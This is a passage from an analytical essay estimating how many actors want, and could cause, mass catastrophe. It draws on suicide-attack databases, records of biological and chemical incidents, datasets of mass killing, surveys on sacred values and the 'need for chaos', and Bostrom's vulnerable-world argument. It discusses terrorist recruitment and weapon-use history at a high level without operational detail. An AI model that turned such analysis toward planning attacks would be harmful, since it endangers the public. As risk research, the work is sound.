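The recorded totals rose steeply after 2001. Pape's book raised the count to 315 attacks by the end of 2003, according to a review in the National Interest (2005). Crenshaw's *Explaining Suicide Terrorism* cites a list of 443 attacks in Iraq alone between March 2003 and February 2006, and notes that they challenge some of scholars' general explanations. Pape's research centre at the University of Chicago, CPOST, keeps a database that recorded 4,814 attacks in more than 40 countries between 1982 and September 2015, according to the CORGIS Dataset Project.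 The database now runs to 2019. The centre confirms an attack only if at least two independent sources report it, according to CPOST's *The Database on Suicide Attacks (DSAT)*. The database still excludes attacks that governments authorise, according to PRI's *Last decade saw highest number suicide attacks, according to data from University* (2017).

The number of suicide attacks has since fallen sharply. Mendelboim and Schweitzer's *Report on Suicide Attacks in 2017* (2018) counted 348 attacks in 23 countries in 2017, the fewest since 2013. The Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, where they worked, counted 74 in 2021 and 31 in 2022 (*Suicide Attacks Worldwide in 2022*). The 31 attacks took place in seven countries and killed about 360 people. Al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and their affiliates were responsible for almost all of the attacks.

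The institute's researchers offer several explanations for the fall. The main organisations had lost leaders and territory, local security forces had improved, and fewer foreign troops remained in Muslim countries to provoke recruits. They think these changes led the groups to conserve their members and fight in other ways. If so, even groups that praise martyrdom use suicide attacks less when the losses would weaken them too much. The explanation partly supports Pape's emphasis on foreign troops, but most of the remaining attacks targeted local Muslim authorities or rival ethnic and religious minorities, which fits his theory less well.

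### Skill and willingness to die

Pape's attackers ranged in age from 13 to 47, and some had a college education while others did not. To find out whether these differences mattered, the economists Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi compared the biographies of Palestinian suicide bombers who attacked Israeli targets between 2000 and 2005 with the targets and results of their attacks in *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (2007). Organisations sent older and better educated bombers to more important targets, such as those in large cities. These bombers were also less likely to fail or be caught, and they killed and injured more people when they succeeded.

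This is how a well-run organisation would use scarce talent. It also means that educated people can be willing to die, and that education makes a willing attacker more dangerous. But part of the pattern may come from how organisations select attackers. *The Quality of Terror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2005) presents a model in which poor and uneducated people are the most likely to volunteer for terrorism, but the organisation accepts only the most able volunteers. The attackers would then be better educated than the volunteers, even if education made people less willing to join. The bombers' education is therefore better evidence of what recruiters want than of who is willing to die.

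In *Why Are There So Many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog collected biographies of about 400 people from the Muslim world who belonged to violent Islamist groups. Many had been to university, and about 44 per cent of those whose subject was known had studied engineering, several times the share they expected from graduates in general. They found almost no engineers in violent left-wing groups.

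Gambetta and Hertog preferred a combination of two causes to explain why engineers were common among Islamist militants. Many engineers in the Middle East had worked hard for a prestigious degree and then could not find the careers they expected. Some may also have had a taste for order and clear answers that made a strict ideology attractive. The Saudi case supports the career explanation, since engineers there had good job prospects and were not especially common among militants. The evidence for an engineering mindset is weaker, because it relies partly on surveys of engineers in other countries. Gambetta and Hertog doubted that groups recruited engineers to build bombs, because recruiters usually care more about trust than technical skill, and engineers were also common in non-violent Islamist movements. They also preferred their explanation to the possibility that a few early leaders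 happened to be engineers and recruited their friends.

Both studies show that skilled people join violent groups, and the study of bombers shows that some are willing to die, but neither shows that they want their group to end. The Palestinian bombers died for a national or religious cause that they expected others to continue, and most of the engineers were not suicide attackers. The combination of skill and sacrifice is consistent with economic models that treat such groups as clubs. An organisation with a self-destructive goal could in principle recruit from the same educated people, but it would have to persuade them to give up the future of the cause as well as their own lives.

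### Who tries to use biological and chemical weapons?

A self-destructive group that also wanted to kill many other people might look for a weapon deadlier than a bomb. Very few terrorists have used one. Turner and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate by Derrick Tin and colleagues that biological attacks make up 0.02 per cent of all terrorist attacks, or about one in 5,000. Tin and colleagues found 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, which the University of Maryland compiles from news reports. Those attacks killed nine people and injured 806. The Rajneeshees' salad bar poisonings in Oregon made 751 people ill, so they must account for nearly all the injuries.

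The percentage is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how many ordinary attacks take place. If these doubled, the biological share would roughly halve even if the biological threat stayed the same. The database also includes only attempted attacks, so it omits plots that never leave the laboratory. The company that first collected the data lost most of its records for 1993, the year Aum tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo.

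*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 known incidents in which people accidentally or deliberately exposed others, or themselves, to a pathogen that could be used as a weapon or that needs similar safeguards. Most were laboratory accidents. The search was not systematic, and the list leaves out infections that doctors and nurses caught while treating natural outbreaks.

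Up to 2005, the list includes only two attacks by non-state actors: Aum's failed release of anthrax and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. State programmes account for most of the other deliberate incidents, including the use of anthrax and other agents in Rhodesia in the late 1970s. The list links that use to thousands of infections and at least 82 deaths, although researchers still dispute whether the anthrax outbreak was deliberate. The Rajneeshee poisonings of the 1980s, one of the few biological attacks to have hurt many people, appear in the terrorism count but not in this list, apparently because *Salmonella* did not meet its rule for dangerous pathogens.

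The University of Maryland also built POICN, a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents involving non-state actors. It includes plots, threats and attempts to obtain materials as well as attacks, with a credibility rating for each report. Most of the incidents involve chemicals, which are usually easier to obtain and handle than germs. W. Seth Carus reviewed the illicit use of biological agents in the twentieth century and found that ordinary criminals had used them more often than terrorists. Some of these criminals were doctors or laboratory workers who poisoned people they knew.

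The most skilled people in these records had limited aims. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters, possibly to revive interest in a vaccine he was working on. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Manheim and Lewis point out that the sender got the samples and the training through research work. The Islamic State used chlorine and crude mustard gas to defend and expand a state. IHS Conflict Monitor counted at least 52 chemical attacks by the group in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2016. Aum is the clearest example of a group that obtained unconventional weapons and wanted a worldwide catastrophe.

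States have had far greater capability. Turner and colleagues describe Unit 731, the Japanese army's biological warfare programme in the Second World War, which had more than 10,000 employees and tested germs on prisoners and Chinese towns. Estimates of its victims range from tens of thousands to 400,000. Even so, its leaders were disappointed because they never developed a satisfactory way to spread disease in battle. The difficulty of delivery, even for a large state programme, helps to explain why small groups have done so badly.

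### Mass killing since 1800

Counts of terrorism leave out the largest killings, which governments and armies carried out. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by Althaus and colleagues, counts 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. These events killed 266 million people in total, and the ten deadliest accounted for 181 million of those deaths, or 68 per cent.

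They judge that fanatical ideology was a major driver of eight of those ten. They define such an ideology as one that combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. The eight include the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to competition between states and King Leopold's rule in the Congo mainly to greed. Across all the events, they assign 174 million deaths to fanatical actors and 40 million to non-fanatical ones.

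These results depend on several choices. Althaus and colleagues counted only intentional killing, because they wanted to learn what killers valued for its own sake, and left out accidental famines and epidemics. They began in 1800, which excludes most deaths from the Atlantic and Arab slave trades. They divided the Second World War into three entries. If all three are in the top ten, merging them would make room for two other events, and the number of fanatical cases could then be six to eight out of ten. Althaus and colleagues acknowledge that these choices are debatable and that the death tolls are uncertain, particularly for the Dungan Revolt in China, but are confident that fanaticism contributed to most of the deaths.

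Some commenters thought the method was circular, because a list limited to intentional killings might be expected to contain mostly killings by fanatics. The reply was that people also kill on purpose for profit, territory or power, as the Congo shows. This is fair, but the restriction still excludes disasters that rulers caused through indifference, such as the famines in British India. Including them might make indifference look more important than hatred.

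Another objection concerned the massacre of between 500,000 and one million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966. Western governments that considered themselves liberal encouraged the killers, so one commenter argued that the danger extends beyond ideologies already recognised as extreme. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism had driven the killing, and that it violated liberal principles. That may be right, but it shows how loosely the label "fanatical" can be applied. If any ideology becomes fanatical once its followers commit a massacre, we learn very little from the finding that fanatics commit most massacres. In a better test, raters who didn't know the outcome would judge each movement's ideology as it stood before the killing began.

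The criticism of Pape's sample also applies here. Eight of the ten deadliest events may have involved fanatics, but we can't infer from this how likely a fanatical movement is to commit mass murder. To estimate that, a researcher would also have to include fanatical movements that killed few people or none. Althaus and colleagues themselves think that at least hundreds of millions of people hold fanatical views today, and very few of them will ever take part in an atrocity.

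Despite its uncertainties, the dataset is strong evidence that people with extreme and murderous goals have repeatedly controlled armies, factories and whole governments. These cases count against the hope that the need for competence will keep such people from power. But the Taiping wanted to rule a heavenly kingdom on Earth, the Nazis wanted an empire, and Stalin and Mao wanted to build communism; none of them aimed at self-destruction. Hitler's contempt for a defeated Germany came close to a wish for national ruin, but he set out to win. Nobody has yet run a powerful state whose aim from the start was the death of its own people.

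### What all the counts leave out

All of these datasets include only events that became known. Manheim and Lewis say that some incidents involving biological weapons will almost certainly never come to light, because governments and laboratories have strong reasons to hide them. Known incidents are also easy to miss. An earlier review that searched only medical papers found just three of the 71 on Manheim and Lewis's list. Counts of suicide attacks are probably more complete, because the attacks are much harder to hide. A secret plan for a catastrophe is more like a hidden weapons programme, so it may never be counted.

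Outsiders also judge what each group wanted. Pape coded al-Qaeda's aim as the removal of American forces from the Arabian peninsula, although the group also had wider ambitions. Errors in these judgements matter most when the goal is rare. Suppose that two groups in 1,000 want everyone dead, and that a researcher identifies both but also wrongly attributes this goal to 1 per cent of the others by misreading angry manifestos. The researcher would then list about 12 omnicidal groups, ten of them by mistake, which is six times the true number.

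No dataset counts the groups that wanted destruction and gave up. After the Second World War, a few dozen Jewish survivors of the Holocaust formed a group called Nakam ("revenge") and planned to kill six million Germans by poisoning city water supplies. Their leader, Abba Kovner, obtained poison in Palestine, but British authorities arrested him on the way back to Europe and a companion threw most of it overboard. The group then tried a smaller plan, putting arsenic on bread meant for captured SS men near Nuremberg. More than 2,000 prisoners fell ill, but there is no proof that any died. The larger plan is known mainly because members talked about it decades later.

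Nakam wanted revenge and did not seek its own destruction, but a group that abandoned a self-destructive plan would be just as hard to find. It might leave no weapon, victims or police file, and its former members would have good reason to keep quiet. Without such cases, nobody can calculate how often these plans fail because people change their minds, run out of money or quarrel. If many groups have held such goals and dropped them, the goals are more common than the known cases suggest, but less likely to end in an attack.

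## Experiments and surveys on willingness to die or destroy

Counts of attacks miss some people whom psychologists can study by asking what they would refuse to sell, what they would die for and what they would like to see destroyed. Most of this research asks individuals about imaginary situations, so it is better evidence of what people feel than of what organised groups will do.

### Offers that make opposition worse

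A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material benefits. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people respond when offered such a trade. They questioned 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students supported Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

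All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in the study. The researchers counted an issue as sacred for those who said that no benefit to their people could ever justify compromising on it. By this test, 46 per cent of the settlers held the land sacred. Among the students, 54 per cent held both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes sacred. About 80 per cent of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

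Each participant then read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the basic version shown to students proposed two states, with the Palestinians giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second version added that Israel would pay every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. In the third, Israel would instead formally give up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

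As an economist would expect, the money made people who did not hold the issue sacred less angry and less supportive of violence against the deal. It made people who did hold it sacred angrier and more supportive of violence. Settlers reacted in this second way when the deal included US$1 billion a year for 100 years. They did the same when the added benefit was a life free of war and terrorism, so they were not objecting only to cash.

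Symbolic concessions reduced the opposition. Among refugees who held the right of return sacred, such a concession roughly halved the odds of their reporting joy at the news of a suicide attack, which would lower an even chance to about one in three. The participants did not think the concession made the deal more likely to succeed, so it seems to have mattered to them for its own sake. Some leaders talked in similar terms. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return.

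The deals were hypothetical. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a difference because they test only in the predicted direction, but most of the effects were clear enough that this hardly matters. A bigger limitation is that the study measured anger and support for violence, and participants didn't have to act on either.

The result matters for plans to buy off or deter an adversary, which usually assume that a bigger reward or penalty will persuade more people. Suppose an offer lowers opposition by one point for each person who does not hold the issue sacred, but raises it by two points for each person who does. If 30 per cent of a population holds the issue sacred, average opposition falls by 0.1 points. In an armed group where 60 per cent do, it rises by 0.8 points. Groups that select their members through strict demands are probably more like the armed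 group, so an offer that is popular with the public might harden opposition among the people who have the weapons.

However, the participants who refused to trade wanted land, a city or a right that their people could enjoy, and their refusal did not imply a wish to die. Sacred values help to explain why a group might accept ruin rather than yield, as the temperance union did, but not why a group would seek it.

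### Threats, and the limits of the effect

In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues found that threats can backfire too. They recruited 1,997 Iranians online, mostly men with university degrees, and more than half lived in Iran. In the larger of two experiments, 1,418 people considered a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy and hand their facilities to the United Nations. Some also read that Iran would receive $40 billion, and others that it would face further sanctions if it refused.

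Fourteen per cent of respondents said that Iran should not stop developing nuclear energy however great the benefits. When the proposed deal included money or a threat, these respondents approved of it less and expected it to make Iranians angrier. The other respondents reacted in much the same way to every version of the deal. Those who held nuclear energy sacred tended to be more religious and were more common inside Iran than abroad. They also seemed closer to the government, so they may have had more influence than their numbers alone would give them.

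This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the West Bank and Gaza. Dehghani and colleagues had to combine the people who read about money with those who read about sanctions, and the drop in approval was only just significant on a one-tailed test. In the other experiment, on nuclear weapons, 75 of 579 people (13 per cent) held the weapons sacred, but neither money nor threats backfired. The researchers suggest that Iranians connected nuclear energy more closely than nuclear weapons with national and religious pride. But 75 people may have been too few to reveal an effect, and the two experiments did not differ significantly in how far money and threats backfired.

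*What Sustains Wars*, a review of this line of research, is too pessimistic as a general rule in concluding that programmes to buy off committed extremists could well backfire and that business-like negotiation would probably fail in such conflicts. In spring 2022, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025, *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*) asked representative samples of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank peace deals. Each deal either changed or kept the current arrangements on eight matters, including settlements, holy sites and capital cities, giving 256 possible deals. On average, both peoples preferred 55 of these deals to the existing situation.

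The two sets of findings are compatible. Cavatorta and colleagues assumed that people can trade one part of a deal against another, which people with sacred values refuse to do. An average can also hide a minority that would reject every deal, so a majority might accept a deal that an armed minority would try to wreck. Their survey also predates the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war that followed.

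### Dying for the group

Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group. In the simplest measure, people choose among pictures of two circles, one for themselves and one for the group, to show their relationship with the group. Researchers call people "fused" if they choose the picture in which their own circle is entirely inside the group's.

In 2010, William Swann, Ángel Gómez and colleagues published four experiments in which Spaniards considered versions of the trolley problem. In the basic version, a runaway trolley will kill several Spaniards unless the participant jumps in front of it. People fused with Spain were much more willing than others to say they would jump. They were also willing to jump for other Europeans, but not for Americans. In the last experiment, another Spaniard was about to sacrifice himself to kill some terrorists, and fused participants were willing to push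 him aside and die in his place. Ordinary identification with Spain did not predict any of these choices.

Other researchers have found similar patterns in different groups. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* reports that fused activists were somewhat more likely than others to say they would die to save five fellow activists. The difference was larger when the options were to die to save one fellow activist, save five opponents or do nothing. Fused activists were also more likely to say they might use violence if someone forcibly dismantled their group, but no more likely to say they would use it to achieve the group's aims.

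That last finding counts against any simple link between fusion and self-destructive goals, because these activists cared more about protecting the group than about winning. The trolley experiments don't establish such a link either, since each imagined death saves other members or defeats their enemies. They show how an organisation might find volunteers for a suicide attack, but no participant had to choose whether the whole group should die. Fusion might still contribute to a mass suicide if members believe the group will live on together elsewhere, as the members of Heaven's Gate did.

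*Fusing concept to theory* points out that fused people may express their loyalty peacefully or violently, and that some are willing to harm fellow members they see as a threat. Fused people also expect others to make the sacrifices they would make themselves. This fits how Aum and the Solar Temple treated people who knew too much, although nobody measured fusion in either group.

Leaders may be able to create such bonds through hardship. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* combines a mathematical model with surveys of military veterans, football fans, martial artists, fraternity and sorority members, and twins. It concludes that people who go through painful experiences together can become fused, and so more willing to fight and die for one another. The title of a later study, *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, suggests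 that the effect may need renewing. A group that needs years to prepare an attack may therefore have to keep putting its members through ordeals, which would take time from other work.

### Fighters at the front

People who say they are willing to die are more convincing when they are already risking their lives. For a study published in 2017, Gómez, the anthropologist Scott Atran and colleagues went to northern Iraq to interview captured Islamic State fighters and a few dozen Kurdish and Arab fighters on the front line against the group. They asked how much these men would sacrifice for their values, their comrades and their families, then tested the same ideas online with thousands of people in Spain.

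The people most willing to fight and die held a sacred value and were fused with a group that shared it. They were also ready to put that value ahead of their own families, and they thought spiritual strength mattered more than numbers or weapons when they compared their side with the enemy. *Spiritual over physical formidability determines willingness to fight and sacrifice through loyalty* reports a related pattern among military cadets and Spanish volunteers. Those who saw themselves as spiritually strong said they would sacrifice more, apparently because they were more loyal to their group.

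The fighters' conduct supports their answers, which is rare in this field. But a few dozen men who agreed to talk on one front can't represent fighters in general, and those who had died or run away could not take part. Combat may also have caused the fighters' commitment. A 2014 study of 179 Libyan revolutionaries by Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues found that front-line fighters were as strongly fused with their battalions as with their families. But the researchers surveyed them during the war, after the bonds had formed, so combat may have caused those bonds too.

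Both sides in Iraq wanted to win, and the Islamic State wanted to rule. The study is therefore good evidence that people in a disciplined force can value something above their lives and their families, but it offers no evidence that they wanted their own side to be destroyed.

*Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* describes a brain-scanning experiment in Barcelona with supporters of a radical Islamist group. When participants rated their willingness to fight and die for various values, brain areas that earlier research had linked to weighing costs and consequences were less active for sacred values than for others. One of these areas became active when participants saw that their peers' ratings differed from their own, and more so in those who were more open to peer influence. The researchers took this as a sign that peers might make people more flexible about how they defend a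 sacred value. Inferring thoughts from brain activity is uncertain, but the suggestion is useful because peers might be able to influence a believer when money and threats fail.

People who feel that their group may not survive can also give less weight to costs. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* studied young Israeli Jews' support for violence in the conflicts with the Palestinians and Iran. When they felt such a threat, their support depended more on whether the violence seemed just than on whether it would improve their situation. This resembles the danger in Cuba in 1962, where leaders who thought the country was doomed had less reason to avoid a nuclear war.

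### The wish to burn society down

The studies described so far all concern people who would die for something they want to protect. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux tried to measure a wish to destroy. Respondents to their "need for chaos" scale rate how far they agree with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* quotes their definition of this need as "a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of order and established structures".

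In an early paper from 2018, the three researchers reported that 24 per cent of respondents agreed that society should be burned to the ground. Forty per cent agreed that, when they thought about political and social institutions, they could not help thinking "just let them all burn". Another item is about fantasising that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. This is close to what RISE and Aum hoped for, although people who agree with the item have not said that they would cause such a disaster.

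Arceneaux and colleagues later analysed large surveys in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Among people who scored highly on the need for chaos, some wanted to tear society down to rebuild it, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. The researchers think this need often arises when people who care a lot about status feel rejected and hope to rise if the existing order collapses. On this account, most people who want chaos expect to survive it and benefit.

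Critics of surveys like these doubt that respondents mean what they say. On a seven-point scale, a respondent who clicks at random has a 43 per cent chance of choosing one of the three "agree" options. If a fifth of respondents did this, about 9 per cent of the sample would appear to want society burned to the ground even if nobody did. But random clicking alone could produce the 24 per cent figure only if more than half of respondents did it. Many others may have agreed with a violent phrase to express disgust with politicians.

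The best evidence that this is a serious problem comes from research on a related subject, Americans' support for violence on behalf of their political party. The median earlier estimate of that support was 18.5 per cent. In 2022, Sean Westwood and colleagues ran four survey experiments with 4,904 Americans, using more specific questions and accounting for inattentive respondents, and their median was 2.9 per cent. They did not test the need for chaos scale, so we can't assume its figures are also about six times too high, but its strongest items have similar weaknesses.

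Petersen and his colleagues can reply that, in eight American studies, people who scored highly on the scale were also more willing to share hostile political rumours, whichever party the rumours attacked. This suggests that the scale measures a real attitude in at least some people. Careless answering weakens this evidence, because a respondent who isn't paying attention may agree with the statements about chaos and also say yes to sharing rumours. Westwood's team found that inattentive respondents inflated correlations of this kind by a factor of four.

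### Who would create hell?

The researchers who compiled the dataset of mass killings since 1800 also surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about eternal punishment. They worried that a fanatic with very powerful technology might want to make enemies suffer forever. To screen out casual answers, they counted people as endorsing this only if they met all three of these conditions:

- They agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
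- They chose "Forever", the last of 11 options, when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain.
- They answered at least 1 per cent when asked what share of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever.

Someone who clicked at random would pass this test only about 4 per cent of the time. Someone who always chose the highest answer would pass, but another check would catch many such people. The survey also asked what share of people deserve extremely happy lives, and the researchers excluded anyone whose two shares totalled more than 110 per cent. They also excluded people who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age.

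These exclusions left 1,084 people, about a third of the original sample. The share who met the three-part test was 11 to 14 per cent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Stricter exclusions left 748 people and gave slightly lower shares.

Among Pakistani respondents, about 51 per cent agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and only about 11 per cent met all three conditions. A reader of the published results was startled that a quarter of Chinese respondents apparently thought at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved eternal pain, but the table behind that result included almost all participants. After the exclusions, the share fell from a quarter to 10 per cent.

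The differences between countries are uncertain. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani respondents passed the checks, so those who remained may have been unusual. The companies that recruited the participants differed between countries, and none of the samples was representative. Translation may also have changed the meaning of the questions.

Even careful respondents may not have meant their answers as plans. Many people believe that God has already created hell, and may have agreed with the first statement just to say that evil deserves punishment. Endorsement correlated only modestly with sadism (0.25). The wish is also not self-destructive, since most people who want the wicked to suffer presumably do not count themselves among them. Still, the survey suggests that a sizeable minority will endorse extreme and permanent harm to others, even when given several chances to back out.

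### From answers to actions

People's answers to imaginary dilemmas can be a poor guide to what they do. In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues gave students a version of the trolley problem with live mice. The students believed that five mice would receive a painful electric shock unless they pressed a button to send the shock to a single mouse instead. (No mouse received a shock.) Of these students, 84 per cent pressed the button, while 66 per cent of a group who only imagined the situation said they would. The students' earlier answers to written dilemmas did not predict what they did.

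No ethical experiment can directly test whether people will really die for a group or destroy a society. Researchers have to rely on people who have already taken risks, such as the fighters in Iraq, or on history. People's actions in historical cases sometimes contradict what they said. Khomeini accepted a ceasefire after swearing to fight until victory, and Heaven's Gate members killed themselves even though the group had published a web page against suicide.

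None of these studies measures a group's capability and its destructive aims together. *Cognitive Inflexibility Predicts Extremist Attitudes* comes closest. It found that people who thought less flexibly held more extreme attitudes, measured by agreement with statements such as "I'd do anything to protect the United Kingdom". This is weak evidence that groups with willing martyrs plan poorly, because an organisation can have rigid followers and a flexible leader, and the statements are about protecting a country.

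A better study would take a broad sample of groups, including many harmless ones. One team would rate each group's goals, and another, without seeing those ratings, would rate its money, expertise, discipline and secrecy. The most dangerous groups would be the hardest to study, because they have the strongest reasons to refuse an interview or lie in one.

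## Estimating how many dangerous actors there are

No survey or database shows how many people both want a catastrophe and could cause one. Several writers have tried to make a rough estimate by starting with the whole population and asking what share meets each condition.

### A product of fractions

In *Enlightenment now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) starts with the share of people who want to cause mayhem or mass murder. He then considers what share of them could make an effective cyber or biological weapon, what share of that group would succeed in their schemes, and what share of the successful schemes would end civilisation rather than cause a disaster from which life recovers. Each share may be small, which would make their product tiny.

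Pinker puts no figures on these shares, so the figures below are invented. Suppose one in 10 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 800 people, wants the end of humanity. If one in 10,000 of them has the necessary skill, the expected number of people with both the wish and the skill is 0.08. If new tools reduce the skill needed, so that one in 100 has enough, the expected number is eight.

If the expected number of such people is *m*, the chance that at least one exists is roughly 1 − e<sup>−*m*</sup>. That is about 8 per cent with the high bar, where *m* is 0.08, and more than 99.9 per cent with the low bar, where *m* is eight. Most of these people would still fail. If one in 100 of their schemes works, and one in 100 of the working schemes ends civilisation, the chance that civilisation ends is about one in 125,000 with the high bar and one in 1,250 with the low bar.

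Nobody knows any of these shares to within a factor of ten. If all four guesses were ten times too low, the product would be 10,000 times too low. The calculation therefore estimates the size of the risk poorly, but it shows which assumptions matter most.

### When motive and skill go together

Pinker's second share is the proportion of would-be killers who are competent. An analyst who estimates it from the level of skill in the general population, as in the example, assumes that skilled and unskilled people are equally likely to want to end humanity.

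The desire to cause a catastrophe may well be rarer among skilled people. A biologist has usually spent years in training, works among colleagues who might notice odd behaviour, and has a career to lose. Severe mental illness or all-consuming hatred can also make it hard to finish a degree. But someone who wants a catastrophe has a reason to acquire the skill. An ideology can also appeal especially to educated people, as the number of engineers among violent Islamists suggests.

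The expected number of people with both the wish and the skill depends heavily on which of these tendencies is stronger:

| How common the wish is among skilled people | One in 10,000 has the skill | One in 100 has the skill |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as common as in the population | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| Equally common | 0.08 | 8 |
| Ten times as common | 0.8 | 80 |

A tool that makes the ability easier to acquire may also change which row applies. Suppose long training filters out most dangerous people, so that the wish is a tenth as common among today's experts as in the general population. The expected number of dangerous actors is then 0.008. If a new tool gives the same ability to one person in 100, nearly all of the newly able people will have skipped the training, and the wish will be about as common among them as in the general population. The expected number rises to about eight, a thousandfold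 increase, although the number of people with the ability has risen only a hundredfold.

### When one person is not enough

A few people almost certainly want humanity dead, but if an attack needs several of them, as Kallenborn and Ackerman expect, they have to find one another first.

The 800 would hardly ever meet by chance, and it would be almost impossible for five of them to form a group that way. If each knows 1,000 people well, each has a one in 10,000 chance of knowing another member of the 800, and there is only about a 4 per cent chance that even one pair of them know each other.

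However, people with rare beliefs don't have to rely on chance to meet. The Palm Springs bomber met his alleged helper online. If 80 of the 800 visited the same website, they could easily find one another, although the police could find them there too. Any group they formed would also risk defection, and that risk would grow with each new member.

A bigger problem with this calculation is that it assumes people already have the wish when they join a group. Aum Shinrikyo's leader changed what some of his followers were willing to do, and hid his plans from most of the others.

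For groups, it therefore makes more sense to count leaders and organisations. Suppose the world has 10,000 groups whose members obey their leader in almost everything. If one in 1,000 of the leaders comes to want everyone dead, and one in 100 of those leaders has a group with the necessary skill, the expected number of dangerous groups is 0.1. This is about the same as the expected number of dangerous individuals in the first example, and it does not depend on like-minded strangers meeting. These figures are also invented, and the true share of leaders with such a goal may be much smaller, since few ideologies support human extinction.

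### What the rarity of easy attacks shows

Pinker also argues that people who want to cause mayhem must be rare because easy attacks so seldom happen. Someone could poison a few packets of medicine in a shop and force the manufacturer into a very expensive recall, or drive a car into a crowd. Neither needs much planning or any special knowledge.

We can check a guess about how many people have a dangerous motive against the number of attacks that occur. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people were ready to drive into a crowd at some time in the next ten years, there would be 8,000 such people and, if nothing stopped them, about 800 attacks a year. Researchers who collect cases of deliberate vehicle attacks on crowds have found far fewer. The wish must therefore be rarer than that, or something must stop most of the people who have it.

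The number of easy attacks can change quickly. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Attackers used vehicles in Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York within the next 16 months. The attack in Nice had shown other people that a lorry could kill many people, though driving one was no easier than before.

The record of easy attacks is also weak evidence about people who want everyone dead, though it is much better evidence about angry, impulsive people. Someone who wants everyone dead gains nothing from killing a dozen strangers and going to prison, and has good reason to live quietly while preparing something larger.

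### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, accepts that very few people would want to destroy civilisation and asks what would happen if doing so became easy. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at high cost to themselves. He argues that a large and varied population will include some people willing to take almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating.

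Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Building a bomb later turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

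Governments could hardly have kept such a discovery secret. If they banned nuclear physics without saying why, physicists would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. Explaining the ban would spread the secret. Governments could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but Bostrom thinks many cities would be destroyed before the governments finished.

The danger in this scenario comes from hundreds of people who each destroy one city. No single person can end civilisation, because it would still be very hard to carry bombs to hundreds of cities without the police noticing. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, as the devastation of civilisation. The 800 people in the earlier example would reach that total if each killed 1.5 million.

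Few of the bombers in Bostrom's scenario have a self-destructive goal. Some want revenge or money, some are deluded, and some just want to see what would happen. The number of dangerous people therefore depends on both what people want and what the available weapon does. Almost nobody has a use for a disease that kills everyone, but an extortionist could use a bomb that destroys one city.

The difficulty of the attack matters too. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five moderately skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. If the same team could instead make a disease that kills billions after a single release, he predicts that civilisation would probably end within a few years. As evidence that someone would do it, he notes that Aum and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

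That evidence supports his claim about bombs better than his claim about the disease. Al-Qaeda wanted Muslims to live under its kind of government, so it had a strong reason not to release something that would kill them too. Aum expected its own members to survive, and might have released such a disease because of that belief. This is one reason groups that expect survivors are nearly as dangerous as omnicidal ones.

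In an essay for Aeon, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe repeat that some people will always be willing to take such actions. There might still be fewer of them, which would help more if few capable attackers were expected to begin with. On the earlier figures, if the expected number of capable attackers falls from eight to four, the chance of at least one falls only from 99.97 to 98 per cent. If the expected number falls from 0.08 to 0.04, the chance halves, from about 8 to 4 per cent. Programmes that persuade people to give up violent beliefs are therefore most useful while the weapons are still hard to make.

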